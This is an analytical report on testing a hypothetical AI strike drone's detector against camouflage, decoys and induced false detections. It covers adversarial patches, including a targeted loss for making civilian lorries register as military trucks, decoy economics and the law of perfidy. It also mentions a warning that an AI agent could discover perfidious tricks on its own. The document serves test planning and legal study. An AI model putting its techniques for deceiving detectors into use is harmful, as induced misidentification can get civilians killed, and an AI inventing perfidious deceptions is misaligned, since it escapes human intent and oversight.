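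Researchers have studied how visible optimised camouflage is to people less carefully than its name suggests. Fang and colleagues asked participants which of three edited vehicles best matched a reference. When the reference was a typical object, participants chose the team's version in 85 per cent of cases. Yan and colleagues report a colour similarity of 75 per cent with the background, against 64 per cent without their colour penalty. Neither figure measures how often a person would overlook the target. Newdick points out that striped trucks are far more conspicuous than plain ones. Developers could train a drone to look for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them.

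### Whether conventional concealment dominates

For a parked truck, there is a strong case that conventional concealment is at least as good as the alternatives on every point and better on some. A net under trees requires no knowledge of the model, hides the truck from the operator as well as the detector, and still works after a software update. Developers can retrain a detector on partly covered trucks, but it can't recover a shape that the camera never recorded.

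Direct evidence is scarce, and none of the four 2026 studies compares a computed pattern with a net on the same vehicle. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) compares ordinary photographs of seven types of military vehicle with 303 photographs of the same types under foliage, nets or multispectral camouflage, which is designed to work against several kinds of sensor. It includes no computed patterns. Most of the pictures are close-ups from the ground in which the vehicle is plainly visible, so they mainly test whether a model can tell similar vehicles apart, rather than whether it can find a vehicle, which a drone searching a road has to do first.

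Fang and colleagues come closest to a fair comparison because they report results before and after they bring in the detector. The table gives the average precision they report, on a scale from 0 to 100, for cars in aerial pictures of New Zealand. The pictures have a ground sample distance of 12.5 centimetres, half that of the invented strike drone's daylight camera at 300 metres.

| How the car looks | Faster R-CNN | ViTDet |
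|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98.3 | 97.8 |
| Like its surroundings, without using the detector | 92.4 | 85.2 |
| Like a typical object, without using the detector | 77.2 | 52.9 |
| Like its surroundings, computed against the detector | 18.3 | 13.7 |
| Like a typical object, computed against the detector | 27.5 | 11.1 |

Matching the cars' colours to the ground barely hid them. Making them look like a typical object worked much better and gave about half of the full reduction against ViTDet, though computation still added a lot. These results count against the claim that conventional concealment dominates, at least where it means only matching colours. But the edits kept every car's shape, while a net changes the outline and covers the wheels and windows. The computed edits also relied on full access to the detector and perfect control of the pixels, which no field crew has.

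A moving truck can't hide under trees, branches blow off it, and smoke lasts only minutes and gives away its position. Paint and fitted panels keep working on the road. But an operator who watches the whole video will see a striped truck even if the detector misses it. RFE/RL reports that newer drones might let one person oversee several at once. That person would rely on the software to point out targets, so a missed detection would more often mean a missed truck.

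Conventional concealment is therefore probably the enemy's best choice for parked trucks, particularly against a drone with a thermal camera. For moving trucks, the evidence doesn't yet favour any of the options.

### Treatments for the strike drone's test

For the strike drone and its hidden-box enemy, the testers should give the red team the following treatments to use on the same types of truck.

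| Treatment | Reason to include it |
|---|---|
| Plain truck | Baseline for everything else |
| High-contrast stripes | The enemy can apply them overnight, and crews already do so in Ukraine |
| Net and foliage, on parked trucks | The usual method, and probably the strongest against the daylight camera |
| Net with a heat screen over engine and exhaust | Tests whether the thermal camera makes up for the daylight one |
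| Pattern computed on surrogate models | The best a well-funded hidden-box enemy could do |
| Random pattern in the same colours | Size-matched control for the computed pattern |
| Pattern computed on the real detector | Shows what a readable captured drone would be worth |

If flying time is short, the testers should drop treatments from the bottom up. If stripes or nets already defeat the drone, the enemy has little reason to compute a pattern, and the developers have a more urgent problem than a stolen model. If the testers drop the random pattern, they should also drop the computed one, because it would have no control.

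Smoke needs separate runs because it hides everything on the road and its success depends on when the crew releases it. Painted trucks, like patched ones, need to be tested over the whole approach. From 300 metres, stripes narrower than about half a metre will blur towards grey in the daylight camera, so the truck may look pale during the search and visibly striped later. The operator should see the whole video in half of the runs and only what the detector flags in the other half. Each run should include some civilian lorries with bright advertising on their sides, because a detector retrained to catch strangely painted trucks may flag these lorries too.

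## Decoys and false targets

A decoy is an object or emitter that an army builds so that its opponent will mistake it for a real target. Patches, paint and nets make a truck harder to recognise, while decoys surround it with things that resemble trucks, so that the opponent wastes weapons on them or runs out of time before reaching the real one.

Decoys require almost no knowledge of the model. Designing a computed pattern requires the detector or a good surrogate, but a decoy builder only copies the features that make a truck recognizable, such as its outline, wheels and size. Any useful detector has to respond to these features, whatever its architecture, and so does a person. Replacing the model every month therefore does little against decoys. Since a detector trained to ignore a truck's outline would miss real trucks, developers can only train it on the differences between decoys and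 real trucks, which shrink as the builder spends more.

The enemy needs to know which sensors its opponent uses. It owns the real trucks, so it can photograph a truck and a decoy side by side from the usual search height and correct any visible differences in the decoy. If a drone strikes the decoy, the enemy learns that it passed as a target and loses only the decoy.

### Five cues and their sensors

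The last column of the table is a judgement about the weak points of a simple decoy.

| Cue | How a decoy reproduces it | Sensor it addresses | What may give it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Inflatable or wooden vehicles, aircraft painted on a runway | Daylight camera | Wrong shadow, no wheel tracks |
| Heat | Heaters or warm electronics where the engine would be | Thermal camera | Heat in the wrong place, or heat that never changes |
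| Radar return | A lens or reflector that strengthens the echo | Radar | An echo with the wrong structure |
| Radio emission | A transmitter, or a staged call | Direction finders and listening posts | Nothing there when a drone goes to look |
| Movement | A decoy drone or an uncrewed ground vehicle | Tracker | Wrong speed or an odd route |

Many of these methods are old. GeekWeek's *Manekiny zamiast żołnierzy. Rosjanie znaleźli nowy sposób na ukraińskie drony* recalls the Ghost Army, an American unit in the Second World War that combined inflatable tanks with fake radio stations and recordings of moving columns. Russia has used inflatable tanks, aircraft and launchers in Ukraine and has painted images of aircraft on airfields. Ukraine has built imitations of howitzers and HIMARS rocket launchers.

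A false radio call can deceive listeners without a physical decoy. In War on the Rocks' *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (2026), Maurin describes a night in January 2025 when he was in a command post at Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine. His side didn't know who held a trench, so he called for help over the radio, pretending to be inside it. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers and an unarmed third person, apparently a prisoner, coming out to check, which revealed who held the trench.

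A decoy's cues fool only the sensors that can detect them. The hypothetical strike drone carries a daylight camera and a thermal camera, so a decoy needs the right shape and perhaps heat to fool it. A radar reflector would help only if another system with radar tells the drone where to search. The thermal camera gives limited protection against unheated decoys, because a real truck parked all night is also cold. If the fusion software rejects every cold truck, it will reject many real ones.

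Movement has been the hardest cue to copy on the ground, so a tracker can check whether a vehicle moves like its apparent type, as the drone-boat study did with boats. Uncrewed vehicles may weaken that check, since a cheap robot vehicle under a truck-shaped cover could join a convoy. Trevithick (2026) reports in *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army To Deceive* that deception is emerging as a primary task for uncrewed platforms in the US Army's new concept of operations. The Army's plans are not evidence that the method works, but testing only with stationary decoys would assume that the enemy has no similar plans.

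### Eight trucks in 28 detections

Suppose that ten real trucks and forty decoys stand along the roads the drone searches. The detector marks 80 per cent of the trucks and 50 per cent of the decoys, and makes no other errors. It produces 8 real detections and 20 false ones:

precision = (10 × 0.8) ÷ (10 × 0.8 + 40 × 0.5) = 8 ÷ 28 ≈ 0.29

Recall is still 0.80, but more than two-thirds of the detections are false. The enemy can make up for poor decoys by using more of them: these forty have the same effect as twenty that always succeed.

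The operator also has to look at all 28. At three minutes each, the time the analyst has in Airwars' fictional account, the review grows from 24 minutes to 84, even if the operator correctly rejects every decoy.

The obvious response is to raise the confidence threshold. The figures below are invented, and assume that decoys usually score somewhat lower than trucks.

| Threshold | Trucks marked (of 10) | Decoys marked (of 40) | Precision | Recall |
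|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 8 | 20 | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| 0.70 | 6 | 12 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 3 | 4 | 0.43 | 0.30 |

Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.90 removes 16 of the 20 false detections but also loses five of the eight trucks. More than half of the remaining detections are still decoys. If the detector scored decoys exactly like trucks, raising the threshold would lose trucks without improving precision.

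Raising the detection threshold can make precision worse. A sensible enemy puts nets over its real trucks and leaves the decoys in the open. If the nets cut the detection rate for trucks to 30 per cent, the drone marks 3 trucks and 20 decoys, and precision drops to 0.13. The decoys may now score higher than the trucks, and if they do, raising the threshold removes the trucks first.

### What each side pays

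Suppose that each drone costs $6,000, flies one way, and always destroys what it attacks, and that the operator approves every detection. The price of attacking one real truck is then:

cost per truck = drone price ÷ precision

Without decoys, the cost per truck hit is $6,000. With a precision of 8 ÷ 28, it rises to $21,000, because $120,000 of the $168,000 spent on the 28 attacks goes on decoys. At the 0.90 threshold, the cost falls to $14,000 per truck, but only three trucks are hit.

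Maurin estimates that high-end inflatable armoured vehicles cost $10,000 to $100,000 each. Even at the lowest price, losing 20 of them costs the enemy $200,000, which is more than the drones that destroyed them cost. The drones also hit the same eight trucks as before, so the decoys were a poor investment.

The result changes if the opponent has only ten drones in the area. It would use eight of them on the eight trucks if there were no decoys. If it can't tell which of the 28 detections are real, it picks ten of them and on average hits about three trucks and seven decoys. The enemy loses about $71,000 worth of inflatables and saves about five trucks, which is worthwhile if a loaded truck is worth more than about $14,000, as nearly all military trucks are. A planner therefore needs to know whether the opponent is short of drones, money or time, since expensive decoys help mainly when drones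 or time are scarce.

Cheap drones are harder to exhaust with decoys. Ukraine's commander of unmanned forces said mass-produced first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers by video, cost $400 each without the explosive and special sensors. In 2024 a version with a thermal camera cost roughly $2,500. A decoy meant only to use up the basic version would have to cost much less than $400, and Maurin knows of no documented use of ground emitters that cheap.

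Trading cheap decoys for expensive missiles has worked better in the air. Since 2024 Russia has sent unarmed Gerbera and Parodiya drones, made of foam and wood, alongside armed ones. Each carries a Luneburg lens, which reflects radar waves back to their source and gives a small drone a much larger echo. The decoys cost less than $10,000 each and, according to press reports, make up half of the swarms. A Western interceptor missile costs several hundred thousand dollars or more. Ukraine has since built interceptor drones such as the Sting, which costs $2,500. A decoy that costs close to $10,000 is more expensive than the Sting that destroys it, but it may still distract the defenders from an armed drone.

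### Claimed and confirmed tanks in Kosovo

NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999, and its pilots attacked Yugoslav forces in Kosovo that were hiding, dispersing and setting out decoys. At the end of the war NATO officials claimed that they had disabled 150 of an estimated 400 tanks in the province, according to the Los Angeles Times (1999). They soon reduced this to 110. A NATO team then visited 429 locations in July and checked 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns. The Independent gives the team's breakdown:

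| Finding | Reported strikes | Share of the 181 |
|---|---|---|
| Wreck found | 26 | 14 per cent |
| No wreck, but several sources agreed | 67 | 37 per cent |
| Repeat report of the same hit | 19 | 10 per cent |
| Impossible to confirm | 60 | 33 per cent |
| Decoy | 9 | 5 per cent |

NATO counted the first two rows as successful strikes, for a total of 93. In May 2000 *Newsweek* reported only 14. The difference is partly a matter of definition, because the 26 wrecks were 14 tanks and 12 self-propelled guns, as a British minister explained in Hansard (2000). The dispute is over the 67 strikes that left no wreck.

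Brigadier General John Corley, who led the survey, said Yugoslav forces had quickly removed damaged equipment. *Disjointed War*, a RAND history of the campaign, doubts that they removed much. Another NATO team found no drag marks, and the Yugoslavs had few heavy recovery vehicles and were under constant air attack. Yugoslavia's declarations to an arms control body show its tank count falling by nine over the year, from 1,025 to 1,016. NATO found 14 wrecked tanks, so the declarations can't be a full count of combat losses, but they make a loss of many dozens hard to believe.

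Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* traced *Newsweek*'s story to a working draft and quoted Corley's denial that anyone had suppressed a report. In a letter to Air & Space Forces Magazine, a *Newsweek* reporter replied that the survey had first supported only 77 strikes, and reached 93 by reclassifying 16 it had logged as repeat hits.

The survey found only nine decoys among the 181 strikes, and 25 when it included other vehicles and artillery. The Los Angeles Times reported that many of the supposedly damaged tanks were wooden decoys covered in plastic sheeting. The survey's number is probably too low, because a strike on a good decoy could be validated. The team needed two sources showing that a pilot had hit what appeared to be a valid target, and the pilot's report and the cockpit video could suffice. Some of the 60 unconfirmed strikes may also have hit decoys that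 burned, though others were probably misses.

Even an exact count of the decoys hit in Kosovo wouldn't give a success rate, because nobody reported how many decoys the Yugoslavs set out or how many the pilots recognised and ignored. Any rate would also describe human pilots, usually flying at medium altitude and often above cloud, so a tester couldn't apply it to a detector. Kosovo does show that decoys drew some attacks and that a force under pressure overcounted its successes.

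### Decoys in Ukraine

Berliner Zeitung's *Russische Truppen sollen KI-Drohnen mit Puppen in Uniform täuschen* reports that by August 2023 the Ukrainian steel company Metinvest had supplied 250 replica guns and radars. In July 2024 the head of Ukraine's air force said Russian missiles had hit fake Patriot air defence systems and fake fighter jets. He had an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible, and the defender benefits when an expensive missile is spent on a replica. The claim doesn't show whether people or software chose the targets.

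Ukraine's Third Army Corps credits deception with part of its success in Operation Vivaldi in September 2026. Maurin describes a dedicated unit that used fake signatures and false stories to mislead Russian commanders before the corps retook the settlement of Nove. The corps also struck Russian jammers and drone teams, and claims to have disrupted about 20,000 drones. The effect of the deception can't be separated from that of the rest of the operation, and most of the account comes from the corps.

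In November 2026 Russian troops reportedly began placing uniformed mannequins with dummy machine guns on pickup trucks beside roads in occupied Ukraine. The pickups imitate mobile teams that shoot down drones. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* says the decoys are likely meant to fool drones with machine vision, but that there is no reliable data on whether they work. Much of the coverage goes back to Exilenova+, a Ukrainian Telegram channel that published a 12-second video and guessed at the purpose, so the number of outlets repeating the story adds little to the evidence.

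GeekWeek suggests that the mannequins may also exaggerate Russian numbers, or draw attacks that give away Ukrainian positions. Dummy air defence teams might persuade drone crews to choose another road. Similar mannequins appeared in 2024, and UNIAN's *Росіяни розставляють на передовій манекени-приманки для fpv-дронів*, citing The Telegraph, described them as lures for piloted drones. Keir Giles of Chatham House, a London think tank, thought they could make pilots doubt whether they were attacking the right target. It was unclear whether troops would use the mannequins shown in the 2024 videos, or whether the videos were themselves part of a deception.

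A mannequin made to fool a human pilot may also fool a detector without any changes, so the builder's intention may matter little to a test planner. But nobody has published a measurement of this. Maurin, who argues that armies should aim deception at automated targeting as well as at commanders, writes that "The effect on automated classifiers is my proposal, not an observed result." He also founded a decoy company, Fog Defence, so he would profit if armies took up his argument. He expects any advantage to be brief, because a system trained on confirmed decoys will learn to label them. That should hold better for decoys with a consistent flaw than for close copies of the real vehicle. Decoys that nobody identifies may enter the training data as real trucks and teach the system to mistake decoys for real vehicles.

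### How many decoys to put in a test

Decoys cost money and take up space on a test range, so a planner may include only one or two. A test with so few can overstate the detector's precision against an enemy who uses many. Suppose the testers set out ten trucks and two decoys, and the detector marks eight trucks and one decoy. Its precision is 8 ÷ 9, or 0.89, and a commander who read that figure would expect about nine in ten detections to be real. If there were forty decoys and the detector still marked half of them, its precision would be 8 ÷ 28, or 0.29.

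Testers should therefore report the share of trucks marked and the share of each kind of decoy marked separately. Planners can then calculate precision for the number of decoys the enemy is likely to have. If the system marks 80 per cent of trucks and 50 per cent of decoys, its precision against ten trucks is 0.62 with ten decoys and 0.14 with a hundred.

Estimating the decoy rate also takes enough decoys. If the detector ignores both decoys in a test of two, the true rate could still be as high as 78 per cent, by the same bound applied earlier to the 21 patch photographs. If it ignores all forty in a test of forty, the bound drops to 7 per cent. These should be separate decoys in separate places, because ten passes over one inflatable mostly repeat the same observation.

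For the strike drone, the red team should have at least three kinds of decoy, built on a budget the enemy could afford: a cheap shape without heat, a shape with a heater, and a decoy that moves. It should keep one kind hidden from the developers until the test. Some real trucks should stand under nets while decoys stand in the open, since a test with every truck in plain view would overstate the detector's performance. Some trucks should also have cold engines. Otherwise the fusion software may look good at rejecting decoys only because heat happens to distinguish them from the trucks on the range.

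The formula can't predict what the operator will do with 28 candidates instead of eight, so some runs need decoys in wartime numbers. No published source gives a reliable ratio of decoys to trucks on the ground, but one and four decoys per truck would be reasonable starting points. Operators should know that decoys may be present but not how many, and some runs should have none. Testers should record how many drones the operators used, how many trucks they hit, how long they took, and how many real trucks they dismissed as fakes. An operator who has just wasted three drones on inflatables may let the next real truck go, and a test of the detector alone would not measure that effect.

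## Making civilians or friendly forces look like targets

When a drone attacks a decoy, the opponent loses only a drone. An enemy can also make a detection system mistake a real object, such as a farmer's lorry or one of the opponent's own trucks, for a target, and a strike on it can kill people.

Kwik's legal study of countermeasures against AI, *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (2024), describes several motives for making civilians or friendly forces look like targets. The enemy may want the opponent's weapons to hit the opponent's own side. It may want them to hit civilians, because the outrage could force the opponent to withdraw the system. Or it may not care what they hit, as long as a drone attacks something like a bus or a tree instead of a tank. Zhang and colleagues add that enough false positives may force the opponent to ignore its AI system altogether.

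### Three routes and the access they need

The enemy can mark real objects so that the detector takes them for military ones. It can make its own trucks look civilian, which may lead the opponent to loosen its criteria and flag civilian trucks too. It can falsify identity signals, such as the codes a medical convoy broadcasts, until the opponent no longer trusts the real ones. The entries in the table are judgements.

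| Route | What the enemy must touch | What it must know | What it can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark civilian vehicles | Vehicles that pass its checkpoints or park in its towns | Features that the detector associates with military trucks | Whether drones attack marked vehicles more often |
| Mark the opponent's vehicles | Vehicles behind the opponent's lines, or the opponent's training data | The same features, and how the opponent recognises its own side | Very little |
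| Make its own trucks look civilian | Only its own trucks | What local lorries look like | Whether its trucks survive, and whether strikes on civilian traffic increase |
| Falsify identity signals | A transmitter, or paint for an emblem | The format of the signal, and whether the opponent's software checks it | Whether the opponent holds its fire |

An enemy may not need any computation to make civilian vehicles look like targets. De Cubber, the Belgian robotics specialist, told RFE/RL that forest green paint and the "Z" symbol of Russia's invasion would be obvious cues for a detector looking for Russian vehicles. He was reasoning from how detectors learn, not describing a particular Ukrainian model. But anyone with paint can copy both cues, and the drone operator's enemy controls the roads where civilian lorries drive.

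The opponent's own vehicles are much harder to reach. In Kwik's example, the enemy poisons a system so that it classifies its owner's tanks as hostile, which requires access to the training data.

The enemy needs the least access to disguise its own military trucks. The disguise makes them harder to find, which gives the opponent a reason to loosen its criteria but doesn't force it to.

The usefulness of a false identity signal depends on the sensors of the system it is meant to fool. According to *A next generation protective emblem*, medical units can identify themselves with a red cross or similar emblem, which may be visible to infrared devices, and with lights, radio signals or radar beacons. The strike drone has only cameras, so a painted emblem could affect it directly, but a false radio code would affect it only if another system with a receiver told it where to search.

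### Creating a detection and suppressing one

*NaturalAE* (2020) distinguishes hiding attacks, which make a detector miss an object, from appearing attacks, which make it report a chosen object that isn't there. Detectors in the YOLO family show why these are different problems. For each candidate box, they multiply two numbers:

score for "military truck" = objectness × probability that the object is a military truck

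To hide a truck, the enemy must push this score below the threshold in every box that fits the truck, because the detector will report the truck if even one box scores above it. The enemy can do this by lowering either number. To create a false detection, the enemy needs only one box to score above the threshold, but both numbers in that box must be fairly high.

An enemy can cause a false detection more easily with a real civilian lorry than with bare ground. Suppose that the threshold is 0.50 and a lorry has an objectness of 0.90 and a 0.05 probability of being a military truck, so its score is 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045. The objectness is already high because the lorry is a real object, so the enemy has to raise only the probability, to about 0.56. On an empty road, it would have to raise both numbers from near zero. The difference is smaller if the developers trained the detector to treat civilian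 lorries as background, since the objectness would then start low.

A patch designer can reuse the method for hiding vehicles, with a different loss. Instead of lowering the highest score in the picture, the program picks one box, b, and minimises:

L = −log(objectness of b) − log(probability of the chosen class in b)

The loss falls to zero only when both numbers reach 1. To make civilians or friendly forces look like targets, the enemy needs a specific wrong answer, whereas an enemy hiding a truck can accept any answer except "military truck". Kwik notes that attacks aiming for a specific error are harder, and that the enemy often can't see which label the system produced.

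*DPatch* (2018) first tested a published patch that makes classifiers label a picture as a toaster. It didn't fool Faster R-CNN, a detector that examines about 20,000 regions of a picture, far more than the patch could affect. The researchers then computed a patch against the detector itself. With the targeted version, the detector reported the patch and missed every other object in the picture, so one pattern could cause a false detection and hide real trucks at the same time. The patch could be as small as 40 by 40 pixels, but at the strike drone's ground sample distance of 25 centimetres that is a square 10 metres wide, four times the width of a truck. The researchers also inserted the patch into image files, which is easier than printing it.

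A patch can hide objects from a detector without touching them. The patch in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (2019) made YOLOv3 miss virtually every object in view, including those far from the patch.

### What researchers have shown with real objects

The best-known physical example is a 3D-printed turtle made at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2017. Google's image classifier labelled it a rifle with around 90 per cent confidence, and still did so when the researchers rotated it. The test did not cover object detectors, which must also locate objects within an image.

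*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), by Eykholt and colleagues, comes closer to the military problem. It presents a sticker that makes the detector YOLOv2 report stop signs that don't exist. The researchers had full access to the model. They also used a printed poster or two stickers to hide real stop signs, which the detector then missed in about 85 per cent of video frames indoors and 64 to 73 per cent outdoors. Those figures measure hiding, so a planner shouldn't use them as success rates for creating false detections.

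Other researchers have made detectors mislabel objects that they still find. *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017) describes a full-size printed stop sign that YOLO mislabelled or missed. *You Cannot Easily Catch Me* (2021) reviews Universal Physical Camouflage, a method in which volunteers wore specially patterned clothes and detectors labelled them as dogs. These results show that targeted misclassification can work on physical objects, but neither involves a military vehicle or a view from the air.

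A computed pattern on a civilian lorry is unlikely to work while the strike drone searches, though it might as the drone closes in. *Towards robust sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports that a patch covering 10 per cent of a picture changed a classifier's answer in about 89 per cent of simulated cases. But from 300 metres, a lorry's roof, 8 metres by 2.5, is only about 320 pixels in the drone's daylight camera, so a patch covering a tenth of it would have 32 pixels in all. The patches that Shrestha and colleagues simulated from above worked well only when they spanned at least 47 pixels in each direction. Green paint would survive the blurring because it covers the whole vehicle and has no fine detail to lose, so testers should try it before patches.

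Patches are also easier to defend against than paint. *You Cannot Easily Catch Me* notes that most patches are large and have textures that don't fit their surroundings, so a second program can find and reject them. Sending suspicious detections to an operator instead of a weapon could prevent a strike on a lorry with a patch on it, but the program would probably not flag a lorry painted plain green.

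### Ten military trucks among a thousand civilian ones

Even without interference, a detector on a busy road may flag more civilian vehicles than military ones. Suppose that 10 military trucks and 1,000 civilian trucks use a road. The detector finds 80 per cent of the military trucks, and its false-alarm rate, the share of civilian trucks it wrongly flags, is 0.5 per cent:

precision = (10 × 0.8) ÷ (10 × 0.8 + 1,000 × 0.005) = 8 ÷ 13 ≈ 62 per cent

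If the false-alarm rate rises to 2 per cent, the detector flags 20 of the thousand civilian trucks instead of 5, and precision falls to 8 ÷ 28, or 29 per cent. The table uses these figures to compare two of the enemy's routes. The detection rates for disguised and marked trucks are invented.

| Situation | Military trucks flagged | Civilian trucks flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
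| No interference | 8 | 5 | 62% | 80% |
| Enemy disguises its trucks and halves their detection rate | 4 | 5 | 44% | 40% |
| Opponent then loosens its criteria until it finds 8 again | 8 | 20 | 29% | 80% |
| Enemy marks 50 civilian trucks instead, and the detector flags 40 per cent of them | 8 | 25 | 24% | 80% |

Loosening the criteria brings the share of military trucks found back to 80 per cent, but the system then flags four times as many civilian trucks, even though the enemy hasn't altered any of them. A commander who tracks only that share would think the problem was solved. Marking 5 per cent of the civilian trucks does slightly more harm, but the enemy needs access to 50 vehicles and a marking that works.

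The enemy can also choose how many civilian trucks surround its own. With a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent and only 100 civilian trucks on the road, precision would be 80 per cent. The enemy can lower precision by moving its convoys to a busier road, without changing how its trucks appear to the detector.

An operator can still reject these detections, but how much that helps depends on how the operator works. RFE/RL says the Hornet, an American drone that Ukraine uses, reportedly has a "choose-and-forget" mode, in which the operator selects an object that AI may have flagged and the drone then attacks it. An operator using such a mode has to recognise a civilian lorry before selecting it, however far away the drone is.

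### Ruses, perfidy and machines

Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, permits ruses of war and prohibits perfidy. Ruses, such as camouflage and decoys, mislead the enemy without abusing legal protection. Perfidy means killing, injuring or capturing an opponent by making him believe that the law protects someone, intending to betray that belief. The standard example is pretending to surrender and then shooting. Some states outside the treaty, including the United States and Israel, dispute how much harm the prohibition covers.

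A supply truck disguised as a civilian lorry is a borderline case of perfidy. If it only drives past the drone, the disguise kills, injures or captures nobody, so the prohibition in Article 37 probably doesn't apply. Kwik calls deceptions that feign protected status but don't lead to an attack "simple perfidy", and considers them harmful because they undermine protection for real civilians. If the truck then fires on soldiers who spared it, the case for perfidy is much clearer.

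Lawyers disagree about whether anyone can commit perfidy against a machine. In 2024 Kwik preferred to read Article 37 as protecting human confidence, since a machine only executes its programming. He thought the argument for perfidy was easier to make when an operator cancels a strike because of the false label. *Internet Attacks*, an older paper on information warfare, took the broader view that making an enemy's information systems identify military targets as neutral would be perfidious.

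Kwik later argued for the broader view with White and Velenczei in *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), published in Articles of War by a West Point institute. They imagine an uncrewed convoy that broadcasts humanitarian transponder codes. The opposing AI system recommends holding fire, and the convoy then launches drones that kill people. They argue that this is perfidy because the system relied on the signal by holding fire, as a soldier would have. If this did not count as perfidy, they warn, armies whose systems most faithfully respect protective signals would be the easiest to exploit and would have a reason to stop respecting them. False identity signals could endanger real ambulances in this way.

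The broader reading seems to suit the rule's purpose better, but it depends on proving intent. An enemy whose soldiers wear a computed pattern may know only that drones leave them alone, not that the system labelled them Red Cross staff. Intent is even harder to prove if software invents the trick. The Asser Institute's *Can AI independently decide to commit wartime treachery?* (2025) summarises a warning by Kwik and Adriaan Wiese that an AI agent defending a network could discover by itself that posing as a Red Cross website stops attacks.

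### Precautions, and who answers for redirected fire

Article 57 of the same treaty requires the side that launches an attack to do everything feasible to verify its target, to choose means that limit civilian harm, and to cancel the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. Article 58 requires the other side to protect civilians under its control as far as feasible, for example by keeping military objectives out of densely populated areas. Each side must meet its obligations even if the other doesn't. An operator who suspects that the enemy has painted civilian lorries green can't strike green lorries without making these checks and then blame the enemy.

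Responsibility is less clear when the enemy's interference caused the mistake. If the enemy's action counts as an attack, the enemy must also distinguish between civilians and combatants, and weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage. If it is only a countermeasure, the enemy has more general duties, such as taking constant care to spare civilians. Kwik classifies the action by what the enemy intended or could foresee.

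| What the enemy is trying to do | Is it an attack by the enemy, in Kwik's view? |
|---|---|
| Turn the system on its owner's forces | Yes |
| Turn the system on civilians | Yes, and an unlawful one |
| Cause false detections of any kind, to spread the opponent's fire | Yes, if it can foresee the violence |
| Hide its own forces | Hard to call one, though some lawyers might if the effect is serious enough |
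| Lower the system's accuracy in general | Depends on how clearly it can foresee the result |

The case in the third row is the most disputed. Under the Oslo Manual, a 2020 restatement of the law by experts, the system's owner keeps the attacker's duties if the enemy merely foresees that its interference will make the weapon indiscriminate. Kwik assigns those duties to the enemy, because the owner often cannot notice the interference in time.

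In Articles of War's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (2026), William Boothby, a former Royal Air Force lawyer, suggests that merely deflecting a weapon from its target, without directing it at another, is hard to call an attack, and that the state that fired the weapon would remain the violent actor. He calls his views preliminary and accepts that there are difficult cases between deflecting a weapon and taking complete control of it. An enemy who deliberately marks buses as tanks is doing more than deflecting, so Boothby's objection applies mainly to an enemy who scatters fire without choosing the victims.

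The location of the victims may matter too. Kwik's fictional example in Articles of War's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024) is set in an occupied town. The occupier's enemy hands out turtle figurines at a market, and the occupier's sentry guns mistake them for rifles and kill dozens of people. The strike drone's enemy, by contrast, would be marking lorries on roads it controls. *Scenario 27*, from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, considers a state that hacks an incoming missile and steers it into a neighbourhood on its own territory. It concludes that this isn't an attack, because the treaty defines attacks as violence "against the adversary". The same reasoning would seem to apply to painting lorries, although that doesn't involve hacking a missile.

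If so, an enemy that endangers its own population might escape the attacker's duties while still breaching Article 58. *The redirection of attacks by defending forces* (2021) argues that human rights law also bears on such cases. Exempting the enemy from the attacker's duties would fit poorly with Kwik's framework, which treats deliberately targeting civilians as unlawful without making that depend on which side controls the territory.

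The drone's owner still has its duties. Kwik holds the owner responsible only for interference that it can foresee and identify, but testing can change what it can foresee. Once testers have shown that green paint makes the detector flag civilian lorries, the owner can hardly call that error unforeseeable.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says in its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that commanders and operators must judge whether an attack is lawful, and that an operator who relies on the software's output alone is only a rubber stamp. It also considers an autonomous weapon indiscriminate by nature if its users can't understand, predict or explain its effects. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports that in August the ICRC's president and the UN secretary-general again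 called for a binding treaty.

### Telling accidents from induced errors

None of the works discussed here documents a battlefield case in which an enemy caused an AI detector to flag civilians or friendly forces as targets. The massacre Kwik describes is fictional, the stop signs and the turtle are experiments, and the stripes on Russian trucks were probably meant to prevent detection. The closest historical case Kwik cites is from the Second World War, when false intelligence reports from British agencies led Germany to bomb civilian neighbourhoods. He presumes the aim was to divert the bombs from military targets.

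Enemy interference played no known part in the Minab school strike or the attack on the vehicle during the al-Baghdadi raid, so neither is a known case of an induced error. Counting such accidents as induced errors would exaggerate what enemies can do. But the absence of known cases is weak evidence that there are none, because an induced error can look exactly like an ordinary one. The side that fired also holds the video, the scores and the model version, and may not publish them.

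Investigators could try to tell an accident from an attack by replaying the recorded video through the same model with the suspicious marking edited out. If the detection disappears, the marking probably caused it. They would then need to find out who applied the marking and why, since a company may have painted its lorries green for ordinary reasons. Several victims with the same unusual marking would be stronger evidence of an attack than one. Kwik suggests inferring intent from the technique, because a backdoor that the enemy triggers at a chosen moment is very unlikely to be an accident. All of this depends on the drone's owner keeping good records.

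### Measuring harm to protected objects

The ICRC recommends testing AI decision-support systems with realistic civilian presence and behaviour, as well as an adversary's likely deceptions, but it doesn't specify which metrics to use. A tester should not rely on precision, because it can improve while the harm stays the same. With 40 military trucks on the road instead of 10, the loosened detector would flag 32 of them and the same 20 civilian trucks, and its precision would return to 62 per cent.

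Testers of the strike drone should therefore report two sets of results and never combine them into one score. The first is the share of military trucks missed. The second is the share of protected vehicles that the detector flags, that operators approve for attack, and that the drone would have hit, with separate figures for lorries, buses, ambulances and the drone owner's trucks. Because ambulances are rare, an average across these groups could hide a high error rate for them.

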